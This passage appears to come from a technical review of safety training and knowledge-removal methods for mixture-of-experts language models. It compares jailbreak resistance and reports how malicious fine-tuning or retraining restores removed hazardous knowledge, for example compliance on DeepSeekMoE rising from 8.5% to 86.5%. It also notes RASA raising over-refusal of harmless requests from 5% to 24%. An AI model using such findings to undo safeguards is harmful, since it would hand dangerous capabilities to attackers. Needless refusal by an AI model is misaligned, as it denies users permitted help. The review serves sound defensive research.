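| Experts trained | Compliance, plain harmful requests | Compliance, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 66.4% |
| 3 routed experts per layer | 22.2% | 66.0% |
| 10 routed experts per layer | 18.8% | 63.7% |
| Shared experts | 13.1% | 56.5% |
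| Shared experts and 3 routed experts per layer | 8.2% | 61.8% |

Training the shared experts worked better than training ten routed experts per layer, even though the routed experts had more than four times as many parameters to train. One reason is that the shared experts process every token and so learn from every training example, while each routed expert in this model processes only about 7% of the tokens with even routing.

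However, the routed experts may not have been well chosen. The team ranked them by a score averaged across layers, so it seems to have trained experts with the same three or ten index numbers in every layer. The blocking experiment on Command A+ had the same weakness. The experiment also does not test RASA, which selects experts differently and trains the routers too.

Training both shared and routed experts gave the fewest harmful replies to plain requests but was worse against jailbreaks than training the shared experts alone. In the abstract, Meng and colleagues claim that combining SEAL with router-level defences cuts successful attacks to 4.8%. That figure apparently comes from the run that trained both kinds of expert, which had the same result under a pruning attack but used no router defence. Elsewhere in the paper, they leave tests of SEAL with router-level defences to future work.

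No published result compares RASA and SEAL directly, and the two studies have no model in common. SEAL cannot be applied to the models in the RASA study (OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral 8x7B) or to GPT-OSS, because none of them has shared experts. For these models, a developer would have to train routed experts, or add a shared expert and train it from scratch, which neither team tried. Where shared experts exist, SEAL is simpler because it requires no search for the experts to train. RASA's scores against jailbreaks are much higher, but its training included the jailbreak formats used in its main test, and SEAL's did not.

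### Do these safeguards survive fine-tuning?

Liang and colleagues did not test RASA against later fine-tuning. All their attacks change the prompt, including the one that uses access to the model's internals. RASA has no obvious protection against the loss of refusals that Kim and colleagues found after harmful fine-tuning.

SEAL was tested against malicious fine-tuning, with mixed results. The defended models complied less often than the originals in all four cases, so some of the added protection survived. But on DeepSeekMoE, SEAL had reduced compliance with plain harmful requests to 8.5%, and after the malicious fine-tuning the model complied 86.5% of the time. SEAL did about 10 points better than SEAL++ on GLM-4.7-Flash and 13 points worse on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. These differences show no consistent pattern, so they may partly reflect variation between training runs.

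The test also involved little fine-tuning, with three passes through 300 examples, or about 56 updates if each batch held 16 examples, as in SEAL's own training. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark of resistance to tampering, repeats an earlier observation that defences are often claimed to withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps, but tests by outside researchers support only several hundred. Even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). An attacker may not need to fine-tune if the developer has already released the model without the safeguard, as with every model in the two studies.

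### Does changing shared experts damage the model?

When Zhuang and colleagues added shared experts to SEUF's targets, utility fell sharply. SEAL changes the shared experts in every layer without a comparable loss. The largest drop in average score across five benchmarks was 1.4 points. The SEAL paper's separate breakdown by benchmark uses different starting scores for three of the models and shows small average gains for them, but the change is minor either way. Some individual scores changed more. For example, Qwen1.5-MoE lost about three points on PopQA, a test of factual recall.

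The training objective probably explains the difference. SEUF's test used gradient ascent, which could keep pushing the shared experts towards useless output on all text. DPO compares two fluent replies and measures both against the original model, and its gradient shrinks once training has clearly shifted the model towards the safer one. LoRA's low rank also limits the change to the weights. In Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, training only the shared experts on new tasks barely reduced general ability, which fits this explanation.

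SEAL may still make a model refuse more harmless requests that sound dangerous. Meng and colleagues did not measure this over-refusal, and it can increase even when the model answers maths and science questions as well as before. Shared experts process these harmless requests too, so a stronger tendency to refuse could easily extend to them. RASA raised over-refusal in Qwen3-30B-A3B from 5% to 24% while the model's MMLU score went up.

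## Can a model be trained so that a skill sits in removable experts?

The unlearning methods described so far start with a finished model, so the developer has to find where the knowledge is. A developer can instead decide during training which part of the model learns from which data, and remove that part later. This avoids inferring the location from routing decisions, but removal works only if the rest of the model has not learned the same thing.

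### Experts trained on separate data

The Allen Institute for AI designed FlexOlmo for organisations that want to contribute to a shared model without handing over their data, and that may want to withdraw later. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe four steps:

1. The developer trains an ordinary dense model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public web text.
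2. Each data owner builds a small mixture-of-experts model from it. Each layer has two experts, both copies of the public model's feed-forward network. The owner freezes one copy and the attention weights, then trains the other copy on 50 billion tokens of private data.
3. The owner also trains a router row for the new expert. The row starts as an average of vectors that represent the owner's documents, and the public expert's row stays fixed.
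4. The developer puts all the experts into one model and stacks their router rows, with no joint training.

Training every expert beside the same frozen public expert keeps the experts compatible. In a smaller test with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 46.7 over 24 tasks, compared with 38.8 for a version without this coordination. The full model, with eight experts per layer and 37 billion parameters, averaged 52.4 on a wider set of tasks, ten points above the public model alone.

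To withdraw a data owner's contribution, the developer deletes the expert trained on that owner's data, along with its router row. No other expert has trained on that data, so almost nothing of it can remain. The one exception is an optional step that tunes the router on public text resembling the private data. Because a classifier trained on the private data picks this text, the tuning could leave a faint trace of that data in the other router rows.

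This guarantee covers the data but not the skill. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, news writing got worse and other tasks barely changed. But the public model already scored 76.0 on news writing, against 80.7 for the full model, so there were only about five points to lose. Maths would have been a more demanding test, because the private experts raised that score from 8.2 to 48.5.

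Coding might be hard to remove. On the coding tests, the public model scored 1.1, a model trained only on the code data scored 21.0, and one trained only on the maths data scored 15.8. If the owner of the code data withdrew, the maths expert could still supply much of the skill.

### Many small experts

Monet (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) is an architecture designed to make each expert narrow enough to remove on its own. Each layer has 262,144 experts, some of which respond to topics as specific as chemical compounds or US states.

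Storing that many separate networks would take too much memory. Monet stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves in each layer, and every pairing counts as an expert. Leaving out small constant terms, one version computes

$$E_{ij}(u) = V_j\,\phi(A_i u)$$

where $A_i$ is one of the first halves, $V_j$ is one of the second halves, and $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function. The router scores the two halves separately and multiplies the results.

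Park and colleagues trained the Monet models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, adding two terms to the usual loss. One spreads tokens evenly across the experts, and the other encourages the router to give most of the weight to a single choice. Neither term uses subject labels, so training does not assign subjects to experts in advance. After training, the researchers labelled an expert as specialised if its routing probability for one subject was at least twice that for any other. This method still identifies experts by how they are used, so it remains uncertain whether they store the knowledge. But under the same rule, OLMoE had no specialised experts, which suggests that Monet's design separates subjects better.

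| Experts removed | Change in the target skill | Average change in the others |
|---|---|---|
| One of 14 MMLU subjects | −0.4 to −5.5 points | −0.2 points |
| One of six programming languages | −9.1 to −30.6 points | −0.6 to −1.8 points |

Deleting a subject's experts had small side effects, but it also lowered the MMLU score on that subject by only 2.7 points on average. Models of the size tested, about 1.4 billion parameters, score 34% to 35% on MMLU, about ten points above chance, so the deletion removed roughly a quarter of the model's above-chance performance. The effect was much larger for programming languages. After the Python experts were deleted, the share of Python problems that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts fell by 30.6 points.

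The team also removed experts whose use correlated with toxic text. Removing 4.1% of the experts lowered the model's probability of continuing a toxic prompt with toxic text from 93% to 77% and did not change general performance. Removing 14.4% lowered the probability to 56% and reduced general performance by about one point.

Each stored half belongs to 512 experts, so deleting one expert can only block the pairing of its two halves. The halves themselves have to stay because 511 other experts use each one. Anyone with the weights could allow the pairing again. Park and colleagues measured performance directly after removal, so their results do not show how quickly fine-tuning would restore the skill.

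### Controlling which weights each text can change

Gradient routing applies the same idea to dense models. All the data goes into one training run, but the developer controls which weights each piece of text can update. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) added extra neurons to a small model, directed updates from the target text into them, and deleted those neurons after training.

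One experiment compared gradient routing with DEMix, a design in which one expert trains on the text to be forgotten and another on everything else. The model had 28 million parameters and was trained on children's stories, and the aim was to make it forget stories that mentioned forests or trees. When all the forest stories were labelled, deleting the DEMix forest expert worked. When some were unlabelled, the other expert learned from them, and deleting the forest expert made the model better at such stories. Gradient routing still removed the topic with incomplete labels, and did so more thoroughly than leaving the labelled stories out of training.

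Cloud and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call absorption. Once the extra neurons contain features that help with forest stories, the model also uses them on unlabelled forest stories. That lowers the prediction error, which weakens the training signal for the rest of the network to learn the same features. In DEMix, the forest expert does not run on unlabelled stories, so it can't have this effect. FlexOlmo could have the same weakness, because its public expert is trained before the other experts exist and learns from any private-looking text left in the public data.

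Gradient routing also damaged other abilities. In a larger model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues directed training updates from 20 words and word fragments related to virology into a small group of neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the model needed further training to repair the damage.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a less disruptive variant, called selective gradient masking, in a project involving Anthropic. It treats training text in one of three ways:

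- Text labelled as the target topic can update only the designated weights.
- Text labelled as ordinary trains the model with the designated weights switched off, so that the rest learns to work without them.
- Text with an uncertain label trains the whole model as usual.

After training, the developer sets the designated weights to zero. Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They had reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each block for biology. At any given level of general ability, the resulting model was worse at biology than one trained without the biology articles.

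### How well does removal withstand retraining?

Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their models on an equal mixture of biology and other text until the models predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything did. The strict filter also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental articles.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after training | 50 | 13 million |
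| Biology articles left out | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Restoring biology after masking took about two-thirds as much biology text as the original training data contained (about 137 million tokens), compared with about a tenth after RMU. Recovery after masking therefore looks much more like relearning the subject than uncovering knowledge the model still had. Masking also made the model slightly worse in general, which probably explains some of its resistance to relearning. After correction for this, recovery in the later stages matched that of the model trained without biology articles.

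The earlier gradient-routing results were less convincing. In the 28-million-parameter model with complete labels, gradient routing resisted retraining about as well as RMU after Cloud and colleagues accounted for general damage to the model, and data filtering did better than both. They repaired the 0.7-billion-parameter model with ordinary text and then retrained it on two biology examples. Compared with before removal, its loss was still 0.182 higher on biology text and 0.032 higher on ordinary text, which makes the correct next token about 17% and 3% less likely, respectively. The remaining damage was selective, but most of the original damage to biology was gone.

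*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extends the approach to larger models and several topics at once. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small network for each restricted topic beside the main feed-forward network in every layer. Unlike experts in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, these modules have no learned router. The label on each training batch determines which module runs, and a developer can later switch each module on or off.

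Training on text about a restricted topic always updates that topic's module and sometimes updates the main network too. Training on ordinary text sometimes switches on a randomly chosen module, to keep the model stable whichever modules are active.

Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter GRAM model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With a module removed, the model resisted retraining about as well as a model that had never been trained on that data, and much better than a model that had undergone unlearning after training. However, the retraining used only about half a million tokens, and the team expects that retraining on more would restore some of the ability even in filtered models. In tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM behaved much like data filtering. Anthropic, which collaborated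 on the research, calls the results preliminary and has not used GRAM in its production models.

### Where can the knowledge remain?

Some knowledge can leak from unlabelled text into the weights that the developer keeps. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the skill to be removed. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After removal, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but those sizes are far too small to predict what happens in a large mixture-of-experts model.

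Related text is harder to deal with because there is no labelling error to correct. In one of Roland and colleagues' tests, a model that had never seen stories about deadlines predicted them as well as an ordinary model did 65% of the way through its training. GRAM with the deadline module removed did as well as the ordinary model at 61%. Most of what the model needed to predict these stories came from other stories. Similarly, general biology teaches much of what someone would need to understand dangerous pathogens. Removing all of that biology would make the model far less useful, but removing only the dangerous part would leave a good foundation for relearning it.

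If a group of experts performs a skill well on its own, other parts of the model may be able to perform it too. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model that had to route all the tokens in a document to experts from the same pool. This grouped the experts by subject without any labels. Keeping only the quarter of experts most relevant to a subject lowered scores on tests of that subject by about one point, compared with about ten points in a standard model. This shows that the chosen quarter is enough for the subject. To show that removing it would also remove the model's ability in the subject, the researchers would have to test the other three-quarters alone.

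Removal also can't stop a user from putting the missing information into the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this, as data filtering is.

### Can the decision wait until after pretraining?

FlexOlmo, gradient routing and GRAM all require the developer to choose the data or topics before training the relevant parts. If the developer later finds that another topic is dangerous, there may be no separate part to remove. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* proposes REX, a method meant to create such a part in a mixture-of-experts model that has already been trained.

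REX finds the experts in each layer that the router selects more often for hazardous text than for ordinary text. It copies them as new experts and scales down the originals. It then continues training with masks similar to Shilov and colleagues'. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, while ordinary text runs without them and updates only the original experts. Both kinds of text update the routers, and two extra loss terms push hazardous text towards the new experts and ordinary text away from them. After training, the developer deletes the new experts.

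REX was tested on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much larger model than those used for gradient routing. Deleting the experts that REX had moved hazardous knowledge into lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions by 48.4 points and changed MMLU accuracy by less than 3 points. The separation was incomplete. Some hazardous knowledge stayed in the original experts, and REX doesn't update the attention weights or shared experts while moving the knowledge. The researchers therefore finish with a light round of RMU.

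Fine-tuning restored most of the biology knowledge that RMU had removed, but it raised the REX model's score only from 32.4% to 42.8%. The two results may not be directly comparable, because REX's procedure puts the removable experts back before fine-tuning and deletes them again afterwards. Those experts can therefore absorb hazardous knowledge that the model relearns. A fairer test of misuse would fine-tune the model without them, as someone who downloads the public version would.

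### How does the cost compare with unlearning afterwards?

Selective gradient masking slowed learning of general knowledge by 5% to 6% in the Wikipedia model. The slowdown applies to all of pretraining. In a run of a trillion tokens, 5% is equivalent to processing 50 billion tokens, 200 times as many as in the fine-tuning that undid RMU in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Unlearning usually needs only a short run on a finished model, so it takes far less compute for a single removal.

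Deciding before training which skills to make removable makes more sense for a developer that needs several versions of a model. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with training five separate models on filtered data, and GRAM produced all five versions in one training run. The developer could also keep a full version for approved users, such as biosecurity researchers.

A version of FlexOlmo with three active experts used 2.5 times as much computation per token at inference as a dense model of the same base size. Keeping the data separate also lowered performance somewhat. In the four-expert comparison, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 after router tuning, while a mixture-of-experts model trained jointly on all the data averaged 51.5. However, the joint model needed about twice as much training compute to reach that score, and it averaged 46.3 when trained with the same compute as FlexOlmo.
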